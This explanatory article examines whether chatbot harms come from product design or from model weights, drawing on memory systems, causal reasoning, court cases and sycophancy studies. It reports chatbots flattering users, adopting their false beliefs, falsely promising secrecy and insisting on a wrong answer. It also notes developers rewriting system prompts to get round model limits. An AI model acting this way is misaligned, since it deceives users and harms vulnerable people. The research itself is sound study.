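# Chatbot harms that come from product design rather than from the model

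## What a chatbot product contains besides its language model

A chatbot is a computer program that holds conversations in ordinary language. It uses a language model, which turns input text into output text according to its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. The company separately chooses the product's instructions, memory, interface, notifications, price and advertising. Two companies can use the same weights to sell a homework tutor and a virtual girlfriend, which would likely affect their users differently. So when a user comes to harm, the cause may be the weights, the rest of the product or some combination, and it takes work to tell which.

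These harms are mostly dependence on the chatbot, false beliefs that it reinforces, crises that it fails to address, and time that users never meant to spend on it. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit, recounts some of the worst reported cases. After a chatbot reassured him, one man spent weeks believing he had found a mathematical formula that could change the world. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, allege in a lawsuit against OpenAI that ChatGPT presented his suicidal thoughts as legitimate. According to *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (Ireri, 2025), they also blame a design feature, the product's memory, which they allege built up a psychological profile of him that kept him engaged. Ireri adds that it is hard to draw a definite causal link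 between memory and harm.

### The path of one message

When someone who has used a chatbot for months types "Slept badly again. Should I just quit?" late at night, the language model receives far more than those seven words.

The company's software starts with the system prompt, a set of instructions that users normally never see. It can set the chatbot's name and manner, rule out some subjects and specify what to do when a user seems to be in danger. Next the software adds whatever it has retrieved from memory, such as the fact that the user began a new job in the spring and dislikes the manager. Without that memory, a new message that mentions wanting to "quit" could just as well be about smoking. The software then adds the conversation history, meaning both sides of the current chat so far, and finally the new message. It joins these parts into one long text, which is the model's only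 input.

The software cuts the text into tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of a word. Layer by layer, the weights turn the tokens into intermediate values called activations, and finally into a probability for each possible next token. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same input can produce different answers.

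Before the answer reaches the screen, a filter may stop or replace it. A filter is a separate program, sometimes a smaller model, that looks for forbidden content. A product can also run one on the user's message. With each refusal, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sends developers a field naming the category of policy behind it. The developer's software then determines whether the user sees a bare apology, a helpline number or nothing.

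Last, the interface shows the answer under a name and perhaps a face, with buttons nearby. Layout can matter even when the words are identical. Joshi and colleagues describe a pop-up that suggests a break after a long ChatGPT session. The option to keep chatting is a large black button, while the option to stop is small, borderless text that reads "This was helpful".

In shorthand, the middle of this path is:

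answer = M_θ (system prompt, retrieved memory, history, new message)

Here M is the language model and θ (theta) stands for its weights. Filters and interface act on the answer afterwards.

A clean comparison based on the formula would hold θ and three of the inputs fixed and change the fourth. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, gives an example close to this. A user asks what to buy to get automatic flash control for "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT returns a general shopping list and leaves the user to check which parts fit together. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and two strobes, and recommends a particular trigger. OpenAI chose the example to advertise the feature, and a single pair of answers is not a measurement, but the example shows how much one input can change the response.

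Another pair in the same announcement comes nearer to harm. An out-of-date memory still places a user in Singapore after the trip is over, and a request for take-out that is open tonight brings a list of restaurants in Singapore. The weights produced a sensible answer to a false description of the user. (A more cautious model might have asked first, so even here the weights are not quite irrelevant.)

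### Why a model remembers nothing by itself

A conversation does not change a language model's weights. An explanation by a programmer, *Training is not the same as chatting* (Willison, 2024), compares language models to stateless functions, which take in text, return text and retain nothing. It quotes an Anthropic engineer who says that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same model file, which never changes once loaded. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's includes an instruction to send the full conversation history every time. When a chatbot appears to recall something from earlier in the conversation, the model has received the transcript again.

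Every language model has a maximum input length, called the context window. When a conversation's transcript exceeds that length, the model no longer receives the earliest parts. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) compares the context window to short-term memory and external databases to long-term memory.

OpenAI added long-term memory of this kind in 2024, and Google, xAI and Anthropic followed in 2025, according to Ireri. In ChatGPT's first version, the model could call a tool to write a note about the user. *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a technical blog post by Embrace The Red, describes those notes as appearing, with their dates, in a section of the system prompt. From April 2025, ChatGPT also kept a user profile, a running summary drawn from past chats. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) got the chatbot to print his profile.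 It recorded that he lives in Half Moon Bay, California, that he is fond of pelicans, and that 25% of his recent messages were of "good interaction quality". He had first noticed the feature's reach when he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume and ChatGPT added a Half Moon Bay sign he hadn't requested. Claude's memory, when Willison examined it, instead relied on a tool that the model called to search earlier chats, and the user could see the call. The same past conversations can therefore put quite different text in front of the model in different products.

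Users mostly do not choose what goes into the memory store. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed ChatGPT records that 80 people had requested under European data protection law and donated. The records held 2,050 memory entries. Only 84 followed a message with an explicit request, such as "remember" or "save"; ChatGPT wrote the other 96% without one. The researchers found the requests by searching for such phrases, so they will have missed some that users worded differently, but probably too few to account for so large a difference. The entries can also be intimate. One that they give as an illustration notes a fear of failure over major career decisions.

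These notes depend on both the model and the product around it. The company built the tool and wrote the policy on what it may store, while the model's weights largely determine when the model calls it. OpenAI has since shifted much of the work to a background process, called "dreaming" in its announcement, which writes a summary from many chats and revises it over time. The effects of such summaries on the answers, and on the people who read them, have to be measured.

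### Looking inside the model

Weights and activations together make up the model's internals. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by reading or altering those internals.

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers give a model several hundred messages in which a user states something false, and record the model's activations. In some runs the model corrects the user. In others it agrees, which is sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery where the user needs correction. The researchers compare the two sets of runs to find an activation pattern that distinguishes them, then suppress that pattern and run the messages again. If the model now corrects users more often and its answers otherwise change little, the pattern probably helped to produce the sycophancy.

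Such an experiment takes the input text as given. It might show how a line about the user's fear of failure changed an answer, but explaining why the input contained that line requires examining the product.

### What never enters the computation

Much of a chatbot product is separate from the model, including the notification schedule, the rewards for daily use, the prices, the age check at sign-up and the app store description. None of these are inputs to the model, and a company could replace the model without changing them.

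Joshi and colleagues use screenshots to document several parts of Replika, an artificial companion app, besides its language model. Users who log in on consecutive days earn rewards that they can spend on clothes for the companion or furniture for its room. A banner invites them to unlock the paid version. New users read that their Replika will be "a companion that truly cares". They also see a promotional line saying that millions have already met their "AI soulmates", and a statement in smaller type that 10 million people have ever joined.

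All of this affects who signs up, what they hope for and how often they come back, though none of it is given to the model as text. It influences the model's input indirectly, because someone who expects a companion will write different messages from someone who expects a search engine.

The input can also include facts about the business. The profile that Willison extracted listed his subscription plan, the age of his account and the number of days he had been active in the past month. What a user pays can therefore enter the model's computation, but only as text that the company's software puts in the input. The profile alone does not show whether this information affected the answers.

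Some deceptions depend on both the model and the rest of the product. In a test of Meta AI, Joshi and colleagues offered to tell it a secret and asked it to promise silence. It replied, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul". The model generated that promise, which is misleading because company employees may read chat logs. A better model might decline to promise, but improving the model would not prevent employees from reading the logs.

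Over time, the company's product choices also affect the model's weights. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* states that the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it does not train on content from business or education workspaces. A feature that draws out longer or more personal conversations will therefore change the text that later models can learn from. The company also chooses the reward signal, the score used in training to make some answers more likely and others less likely, and can tune it to favour answers that users rate highly or that keep them talking. It makes sense to treat the weights as fixed when asking what the rest of the product contributed to a single conversation, but over a product's whole history the effects of the model and the design are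 hard to separate, because earlier design choices helped shape the later weights.

### The features under suspicion

For a list of the design features that might do harm, the CDT report is a reasonable place to start. Joshi and colleagues worked through the existing literature on dark patterns, interface designs that steer users against their own intentions or interests. They gathered hundreds of these from research on websites, games, social media and other technologies, kept the ones that could apply to chatbots, and arrived at 37 patterns in five families:

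- exploitation of data and memory, such as storing every chat by default or making an account hard to delete;
- misleading information, such as a chatbot that claims to be a therapist or states inventions as fact;
- engagement at the expense of the user's autonomy, such as login streaks, or answers that end with a teaser for the next one;
- false social and emotional connection, such as simulated disappointment when the user wants to leave;
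- pressure to pay, such as blurred "romantic" pictures that turn out to require a subscription.

This is a list of places to look for possible harms. The paper calls the effects on users hypothetical and warns that its sample chats may not be reproducible. Its authors know of no actual cases among chatbots for at least two of the patterns: timing advertising to a user's vulnerable moments, and charging users to keep something they already have.

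The families also don't follow the division between model and design. A login streak is purely a design feature, but confident falsehoods come largely from the model, whatever the interface looks like, and sycophancy can come from training as well as from instructions. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern may emerge from a model's statistics without any designer intending it. They still conclude that design choices are often the underlying cause, because some platforms show a given pattern and others do not. But platforms often differ in their models as well, which weakens this argument.

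Their own report describes a case in which the model's weights seem to have mattered. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, an earlier model behind ChatGPT, some users who had grown attached to its warmer tone were badly distressed, and one described the loss as "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond". Retiring the model was a business decision, but ChatGPT remained available, and what these users missed seems to have belonged, at least in large part, to the model.

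## What it means for design, rather than the model, to cause a harm

Critics often blame design for chatbot harms without saying what would count as evidence. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit et al., 2026) describes a causal chain that starts with designing a chatbot to give a single confident answer, hide how it got there and take almost no effort to use. These choices create an illusion of authority, so people rely on the chatbot too much and their own judgement suffers. The links are plausible, but the paper argues for them without testing what happens when the format changes and the model stays the same. One finding it cites suggests that the model matters too. When researchers asked models from several families for a metaphor for time, every model gave one of the same two answers. An interface that showed ten answers side by side would add little variety if the model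 kept producing those two.

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) makes the narrower claim that the single authoritative voice is the "enabling condition" that lets several harms reach the user, including a narrowing of political views. The paper grants that unbalanced training data and a narrow pool of human raters also contribute, but it infers that a common origin implies a common fix. That inference is weak because an enabling condition isn't always the best thing to change. Every house fire needs oxygen, for example, but safety inspectors check the wiring. Testing whether a different interface would prevent the harms requires changing the interface and measuring the harms.

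### Two comparisons

Let H(θ, d) be the rate of some harm when a product runs on weights θ with design d. The harm might be the share of users who, after three months, say they have tried to cut down and failed. Then:

effect of a design change = H(θ, d′) − H(θ, d)

effect of a model change = H(θ′, d) − H(θ, d)

The first line keeps the weights and changes a feature. The second keeps the product and changes the weights.

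Both require deciding what belongs to θ and what belongs to d. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers for definitions and proposed, in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, that the model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture that uses them. This definition excludes the system prompt, the database of stored facts and the temperature (a setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen), but includes an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a company trains and attaches to an existing model. So a companion app that describes its persona in the system prompt has changed d, while an app that trains the same persona into an adapter has changed θ, though users might not be able to tell the two apps apart.

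If harm decreases when a company removes a feature without changing the model's weights, the feature was contributing to the harm, at least with that model and those users. The same feature might have been harmless with another model.

If removing a design feature does not reduce harm, the feature may still be a cause. Suppose the system prompt tells the chatbot to be warm and encouraging, and training has separately given the model a habit of flattery. Either may be enough to cause the harm, so deleting only the instruction or replacing only the model might change nothing. Someone who tested each change separately would wrongly conclude that neither the instruction nor the habit was a cause. Geneticists face the same problem when they disable one group of genes and a second, previously silent group takes over, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*.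 They can detect this by keeping the second group inactive while they vary the first. Chatbot testers would likewise take a model without the flattery habit and run it with and without the instruction.

Swapping the model while keeping the rest of the product fixed shows whether the choice of model matters in that product, but not why, because the swap changes knowledge, tone, answer length and much else at once. If the harm stays the same, the cause may still be a fault that both models share.

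A clean swap is also difficult. Sun and colleagues point out that what companies sell as a "model" often includes filters and a system prompt. Google's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, describes product-level safety filtering. When a company announces a new model, the design (d) may well have changed along with the model itself (θ). If so, comparing users before and after the release measures the combined effect of both changes.

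### What makes a comparison clean

The two formulas rely on what philosophers call interventionism. Roughly, C causes E if changing C in the right way would change E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates "the right way" with a barometer. The reading falls before a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both, but moving the needle by hand doesn't cause a storm. Similarly, users of companion apps might be lonelier than users of search engines only because lonely people look for companions.

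The encyclopedia gives four conditions for a clean intervention. Applied to an experiment on a chatbot's memory, they come to this:

- The experiment alone determines who has memory. If users can switch it back on, the condition fails.
- The experiment affects the harm only through memory. An email announcing that the chatbot will forget everything might upset people by itself, much as a placebo can make patients feel better.
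- Whatever determines who gets memory has no separate influence on the harm. People who turn memory off themselves are probably warier of the product in other ways.
- Other causes of the harm stay as they were, except where memory itself changes them. If the company rewrites the system prompt in the same update, nobody can tell which change mattered.

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares what they do. This setup meets the third condition, but whether the test meets the others depends on how carefully the company runs it.

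Experimenters must also decide how much to hold fixed. In a test of a single answer, they can keep the conversation history constant and vary only the retrieved memory, which isolates the direct effect of memory on that answer. But dependence on a chatbot takes weeks to develop, and over those weeks memory changes what people write. Those changes to the history are part of memory's effect, so holding the history fixed would hide some of the harm.

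A total effect can be misleading too. Memory might make a chatbot more likely to agree with a user's false belief, but also help it recognise that a user who was in crisis last month is getting worse again. If the two effects cancelled out, an experiment that measured only the total would find no effect. The company might then leave memory as it is, when it could have kept the useful part and removed the harmful part.

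### Four places where a cause can sit

The results of the two comparisons depend on which part of the product causes the harm. The table shows the results to expect in simple cases.

| Where the cause sits | Example | Keep the weights, change a feature | Keep the product, change the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the model's computation | A scheduler sends a message at 2 a.m. | Harm changes | Harm stays the same |
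| In the model's input | A stored profile invites agreement | Harm changes | Harm may change too |
| In a design goal trained into the weights | The model has learned flattery from user ratings | Harm may barely change | Harm changes |
| In a fault of the weights that appears in any product | The model gives a false drug dose | Harm may barely change | Harm changes |

Harm from the scheduler is the easiest to attribute to design. A rule picks the hour, the phone lights up and the user loses sleep, perhaps without any language model having run. Attribution is harder if a model wrote the message, since "I keep thinking about what you told me" will probably keep someone awake longer than a notice about new features. But testers can vary the timing and the wording separately, by sending the same text at 2 p.m. and a duller text at 2 a.m.

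Suppose the product has stored this line in a user's profile: "Believes his manager is plotting against him. Reacts badly to contradiction." The product doesn't instruct the model to agree with him, but the line makes an agreeable answer more likely, by an amount that depends on the model's weights, as measurements on real models confirm. Deleting the line would help, and so might using a model that gives such lines less influence over factual questions. The harm occurs only when the line is present and the model responds to it this way.

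Flattery learned from ratings cannot be attributed simply to either design or the model's internals. If a company uses ratings as its reward signal, and users tend to rate agreement above correction, the model learns to agree. The best-known suspected case is OpenAI's GPT-4o, a flattering version of which the company withdrew in 2025. Removing the rating buttons after training does not remove the flattery from the model.

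This flattery exists because a company chose what to reward. In the table, however, it has the same pattern as the false drug dose, so an investigator using only the two comparisons would attribute both to the model. The design goal is the earlier cause, and it does harm through the weights, much as smoking causes lung cancer by mutating cells. Interpretability research might find the flattery in the weights, but not the decision to reward it.

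Separating the two cases requires a comparison that starts during training. A developer would make two copies of the same partly trained model, train one on user ratings and the other on a different reward signal, and put both into the same product. Any difference in harm beyond chance would come from the choice of reward. Few outsiders could run this experiment on a commercial chatbot, because they would need the partly trained model and the training data as well as the finished product.

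The false drug dose is about as close as a harm gets to being caused purely by the model. The weights produce the wrong number, and the error appears in a homework tutor, a companion and a medical app alike. A company could still have its product look up doses in a reliable database or filter out such answers. Either change would reduce the harm without correcting the weights, so the best place to address a fault may not be where it arose.

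### When causes interact

Many claims about chatbot harm say that a harm is due more to design than to the model. An invented example shows how such claims can go wrong. A company's chatbot starts with model A and no memory. Within a year, the company has added memory and switched to model B. Testers send the same 10,000 messages to each of the four combinations of model and memory and count the harmful answers.

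| | No memory | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 3% |
| Model B | 4% | 12% |

From the first version to the last, the rate rises by 10 points. How much of that did memory cause?

Suppose the company added memory first. The rate rose from 2% to 3%, and the new model then raised it to 12%, so memory accounts for 1 point of the rise and the model for 9. If the new model had come first, it would have raised the rate from 2% to 4%, and memory would then have raised it to 12%, so memory would account for 8 points. Memory's share of the rise is a tenth or four fifths depending on the order of the changes, even though all four measurements are the same in both cases.

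We could instead average each factor's effect over the two orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value. Memory then gets (1 + 8) / 2 = 4.5 points and the model gets (9 + 2) / 2 = 5.5. This might be a fair way for two firms to split a bill, but it is less useful as a description of causes because it doesn't predict the result of anything the company could do. Switching memory off lowers the rate by 8 points with model B and by 1 point with model A.

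The trouble comes from interaction, meaning that the effect of one cause depends on another. Memory alone adds 1 point and the new model alone adds 2, so without interaction the two together would add 3, for a final rate of 5%. The remaining 7 points appear only when memory and model B are both present. Perhaps model B follows stored profiles closely and model A mostly ignores them. The 7 points then come from the combination, and there is no fact about which part of it caused them.

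Geneticists had this argument decades ago about how much of a trait comes from genes and how much from environment. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) compares two pairs of workmen. If two men each lay bricks, we can measure what each contributed to the wall by counting the bricks he laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks doesn't tell us how much each contributed.

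Lewontin also criticized the usual substitute, which is to measure how much of the variation in a population goes with each factor. The result depends on the mix of genes and environments in that population. In the invented chatbot, the average effect of memory likewise depends on how many users have each model. If 90% have model A, memory adds an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7 points. If 90% have model B, it adds 7.3. If the mix shifted, two research teams studying the product six months apart could disagree about how dangerous memory is, even though the memory feature had not changed.

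He proposed studying what he called the norm of reaction instead, a table of the outcome for every combination of the factors. For the chatbot, this is the table above. Its four numbers are enough to work out the effect of any change among the four versions, but they can't be recovered from a single percentage "due to design".

The comparative question sometimes has an answer. If model B with memory had produced 5% harmful answers, memory would account for 1 point and the model for 2, whichever was changed first. That answer would apply only to these two models and this form of memory. It would not show that models in general matter more than design in general, because a third model might be far worse than B and a different memory system might be harmless.

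A better question is which change would reduce harm, because it has an answer even when causes interact. A company with model B and memory has a harm rate of 12%. It can switch memory off and get 4%, go back to model A and get 3%, or do both and get 2%. The separate reductions of 8 and 9 points add up to more than the 10 points that both changes achieve together. This is possible because each figure forecasts the effect of a different action, rather than measuring a share of a total. For a company with model A and memory, switching memory off lowers the rate by only 1 point.

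Going back to model A is slightly better for safety in this example, but model B may give better answers to everyone else, and users may value memory. The company might also try a design outside the four versions, such as a memory that stores practical facts but not opinions. It would have to measure that separately.

### Cause, blame and intent

A Chinese criminal case shows how these three can differ. AlienChat was a companion app that used language models from outside China. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted two people behind the app of producing obscene material for profit. According to the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026), the court found that they had written and modified system prompts to get round the models' ethical limits. A defence lawyer disputed the cause, arguing that the foreign models were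 prone to pornographic answers anyway. He also disputed the intent, saying that his client had edited the prompt only to make the chatbot more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs.

The main figures on cause come from a sample of 12,495 chats by 150 paying users, of which 3,618, or 29%, contained obscene material with the developers' prompt in place. Measuring the prompt's contribution would require running the same models with a neutral prompt. The result would largely support the lawyer if the rate were 25%, but not if it were 2%. Even if the models were prone to such answers, the prompt could have made them much more frequent. Other parts of the design may have mattered too. The app ranked popular characters and paid virtual currency to the creators whose characters drew the most interaction, which encouraged long and repeated exchanges, as El País reported in *China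 abre la vía judicial para castigar a los creadores* (2026).

The court blamed the developers because the app's output was highly controllable and predictable and they had real power over it, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地首宗AI陪聊App涉黃案二審未宣判* (2026), a report from a Hong Kong news site. This reasoning does not require working out how much of the outcome came from the prompt and how much from the weights. Someone who knows that a model has a dangerous tendency, and can restrain it, may be to blame for encouraging it even if they did not create it.

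Sun and colleagues say that their definitions lead to the court's conclusion, because parts outside the model had changed the system's behaviour. That claim is slightly too strong. The definitions establish that the prompt was outside the model, and therefore who controlled it, but how much the prompt changed the answers has to be measured.

The intent is harder to judge from outside. The lawyer described a wish to satisfy users' emotional needs, yet the prompt stated that "explicit sexual content" was to be expected. In December 2026 the appeal court upheld both sentences, four years and 18 months. 刘 (2026) reported in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判*, a Beijing News article, that the court also widened the offence from producing obscene material to producing and distributing it. The first court had accepted that private chats lacked the usual features of distribution. The defence lawyer also raised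 the separate question of whether the chats harmed the people who took part in them.

Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, describes a civil case from Hangzhou in which a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and received a wrong campus address. The chatbot insisted that it was right, promised 100,000 yuan if it proved wrong, and invited the user to sue. The user sued, and in January 2026 the court dismissed the claims against the developer. Liang writes that Chinese courts now take a fault-based approach to such cases. In general, this means that a company is liable for failing to take proper care, not for every false answer its product gives.

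A team's intentions do not determine whether a feature causes harm. A team may add memory to spare users from repeating themselves and end up making some of them dependent on the chatbot. A deliberate attempt to make users dependent can also fail if they find the product dull.

Blame is hardest to separate from cause when the harm comes from an omission. Interventionism counts omissions as causes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a gardener who doesn't water a plant causes its death, because watering would have kept it alive. By that standard the neighbours caused it too, since any of them could have watered it, but we blame the gardener because watering was the gardener's job. When a chatbot keeps chatting through a user's crisis, the model's developer, the company that built the app and the store that distributed it may each have left out something that would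 have helped. Which of them to blame depends on what each knew, could have changed and had taken responsibility for. Sun and colleagues therefore want regulators to revise or abandon the legal line between model and system if it stops matching real differences in control.

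## Memory and personalization

Memory reaches the model as text, so researchers can test its effect by adding or removing it on any model they can query. Several teams have done so. Most of the models they tested agreed with users more often when the input contained a stored description of the user, though the effect ranged from undetectable to more than 50 percentage points. OpenAI has also said that memory sometimes made ChatGPT's sycophancy worse.

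### How a remark becomes a stored belief

Memory software generally extracts notes from a conversation, condenses and stores them, retrieves some of them when the user returns, and adds those to the model's input. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong in the first of these steps. A simulated user argues that smoking is about equally common among vegetarians and meat-eaters, so studies comparing their health can ignore it. The assistant answers that smoking habits often differ between the groups and that researchers have to account for this, but the user does not change position.

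Mem0, a commercial memory service that developers can attach to their chatbots, extracted a single note from this conversation. The note recorded the user's belief about smoking but left out the assistant's objection. When a model received the note with an exam question on the subject, it switched from the correct answer to the one that fit the user's mistaken belief. When the researchers replaced the note with a short prose summary of what both the user and the assistant had said, the model kept the correct answer.

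Extraction of this kind favours agreement because it keeps what the user believes and drops the arguments against it. Asking for facts about the user naturally leads to this, since the assistant's objection is a fact about smoking and has no obvious place in a file on the user's beliefs.

Condensing conversations into a user profile can make sycophancy worse. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had a model read the conversation in pieces of 5,000 tokens and rewrite the whole profile in at most 20 sentences after each piece. A doubt that the user voiced once in the first week is lost if any later rewrite omits it, while an opinion that the user keeps repeating can be added back.

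Competing memory systems store notes in different formats. Mem0 keeps plain sentences, Zep keeps a graph of linked statements, and MemOS adds details such as the period to which a note applies. A date at least gives the model a chance to recognize that an opinion is old.

The software often scores stored notes by how close their meaning is to the new message and returns the closest ones, which may still have nothing to do with the question. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that memory systems returned a substantial number of notes even for questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed. A minimum similarity score would screen out many of these notes, but it wouldn't help with questions that merely resemble the user's interests. For those questions, one system's notes had an average similarity of around 80%.

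OP-Bench consists of 1,700 test items about 20 users. It penalizes a chatbot for needlessly bringing up personal details, giving near-identical answers to different questions, and deferring to the user's errors. Models with memory scored 26% to 61% lower than the same models without it. Part of that drop is built into the test, since a model that knows nothing about a user has no personal details to bring up. The items on factual errors are more informative. GPT-4o mini's score for resisting such errors fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it, depending on the memory system. MemOS scored 78% in a separate test of recall, against 49% for a simple search over past conversations, but it did worse than the simple search on OP-Bench.

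The software also has to add some wording around the notes. That wording can present them as background, or it can tell the model to base its answer on the user's personality traits, as Jain and colleagues' prompt did. The second approach is fairly close to asking the model to agree with the user.

### Agreeing with users and adopting their views

Most experiments on memory use invented users, but Jain and colleagues recruited 38 students at American colleges. For two weeks, the students asked the researchers' own chatbot, which ran on GPT 4.1 Mini, whatever they would normally ask a language model. They sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave these conversations to several models as context and measured two kinds of sycophancy.

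Agreement sycophancy means flattering or siding with the user too readily. For example, a user asks whether it was wrong to leave a friend stuck in an airport overnight, and the chatbot finds no fault. Perspective sycophancy means presenting a subject from the user's point of view, which a model can do without endorsing anything. For example, a conservative and a liberal each ask for an immigration policy, and the chatbot gives each a policy that suits their politics.

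To measure agreement, the researchers took ten posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, where strangers judge a poster's conduct, and chose only posts in which the forum had found the poster to be in the wrong. They used ChatGPT to shorten each post into a question that any student might ask. Five models, all released in 2025, answered the questions with no context, with a student's conversation as context, and with a memory profile distilled from that conversation. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

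| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the conversation | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

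A profile thus took Gemini 2.5 Pro from siding with the user in 30% of its answers to doing so in roughly 75%.

For three of the models, the profile raised agreement far more than the conversation it was drawn from did. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize may matter more than the information about the user. Consistent with this, in the two models for which they checked, agreement did not rise significantly more when the model had a more accurate picture of the student's personality. But the profile always came with the instruction, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Researchers could do that by running the same profiles with a neutral instruction.

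Perspective sycophancy followed a different pattern. Students read pairs of short political explanations, one generated with their conversation as context and one without, and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each matched their own politics. On average, adding the conversation did not significantly change the ratings for either Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT 4.1 Mini. But ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher when the model inferred the student's politics very accurately than when it made no guess.

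The two kinds of sycophancy may therefore need different remedies. Keeping political opinions out of memory should make it harder for a model to mirror them, but this might do little about a model that becomes more lenient whenever it is given a profile and told to use it.

The advice questions were rather mild. In one, the user wanted to leave a Super Bowl party with about two minutes left in the game. Shortening the questions may also have removed whatever made the Reddit readers disapprove, so the rates in the first column are somewhat uncertain. The changes between conditions are more reliable because every condition used the same questions.

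### Whether it matters whose profile it is

Some of the rise in agreement may have nothing to do with the user. When Jain and colleagues put in unrelated conversations of the same length, agreement still rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. The study's lead author suggested that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content, according to Zewe, in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, an MIT news article. (Llama's figure needs caution. Some long inputs made it produce gibberish, and the researchers had to discard 55% of the unrelated conversations for that model.)

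A larger experiment at Meta suggests the opposite. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which also covers training, tested 14 models on 3,298 generated messages, each written as if from one of 953 invented people and designed to draw the model's agreement. The paper counts agreement as inappropriate when the model validates a claim it should correct, qualify or resist. An automated judge graded the answers and matched the majority human verdict on 92% of 299 examples.

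Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points when a one-paragraph profile of the invented person in the message came directly before it. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the presence of a profile alone can't explain the rise. Length can't explain it either, at least here, because 32,000 tokens of questions and answers on maths, science and coding lowered the rate by 1.45 points. Long conversations with an invented person, without any profile, raised the rate by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when that person was not the one in the message.

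The two studies can both be right about unrelated text because they used different models and tasks. A long run of technical answers may set a stricter tone than the general conversations that Jain and colleagues used, but neither team tested this.

The profile had less effect when it was further from the message. With the technical text between them, the rate was 2.42 points above the baseline. The technical text alone lowered the rate by 1.45 points, so the profile added 3.87, a little over half of what it added when nothing separated it from the message. With 32,000 tokens of the same person's conversation in between, the profile added only 1.82 points, perhaps because the conversation already contained much of the same information. If a product puts the profile at the top of the system prompt, the profile's effect may fade over a long chat while the chat itself begins to have a similar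 effect.

The user's manner affected how often the models agreed inappropriately more than the profile did. Before personalization, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from people who signalled that they did not want to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% from people who were open to it. A stored line such as "reacts badly to contradiction" might carry that signal into conversations where the user hadn't given it. Testing this would require varying only that line.

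### What a transcript keeps and a note loses

Context may make models agreeable, and results from Bensal and colleagues at the AI company Writer suggest that a few short notes do more damage than a whole conversation.

They started from 598 questions with known answers, of which 198 covered advanced science, 200 medicine and 200 everyday moral dilemmas. For each question, language models acted out a conversation in which a user asserts a related misconception and an assistant kindly corrects it. The tested model then answered the question with no context, after the full transcript, or after notes that Mem0, MemOS or Zep had extracted from the transcript. The main measure was:

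sycophancy rate = answers that switch to the user's wrong option / questions answered correctly with no context

Because the questions are multiple choice, this needs no automated judge. On science and medicine the rates were low. GPT-5.2 switched on 1.5% of questions after the transcript and on 2.8% to 4.3% after notes. The worst case was the model Qwen 3.5, which went from 3.5% to 14.4% with Mem0. On the moral dilemmas, the notes had a much larger effect:

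| Model | Transcript | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

Mem0 had the worst rates with the least text. Its notes on these dilemmas averaged 47 tokens, or about 35 words.

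Moral answers can be marked right or wrong here because the source dataset excludes controversial norms. In one dilemma, a mother loading her baby into the car thinks she smells a dirty diaper. With a stored note that the user thinks it's fine to wait if the baby isn't upset, the model switched its answer. A serious objection is that some switches may reflect a reasonable reading of the task, since a model that has just read about the user's values may take the question to be about what this user would want. That reading is much less plausible for a chemistry question, which may partly explain why the notes had less effect there.

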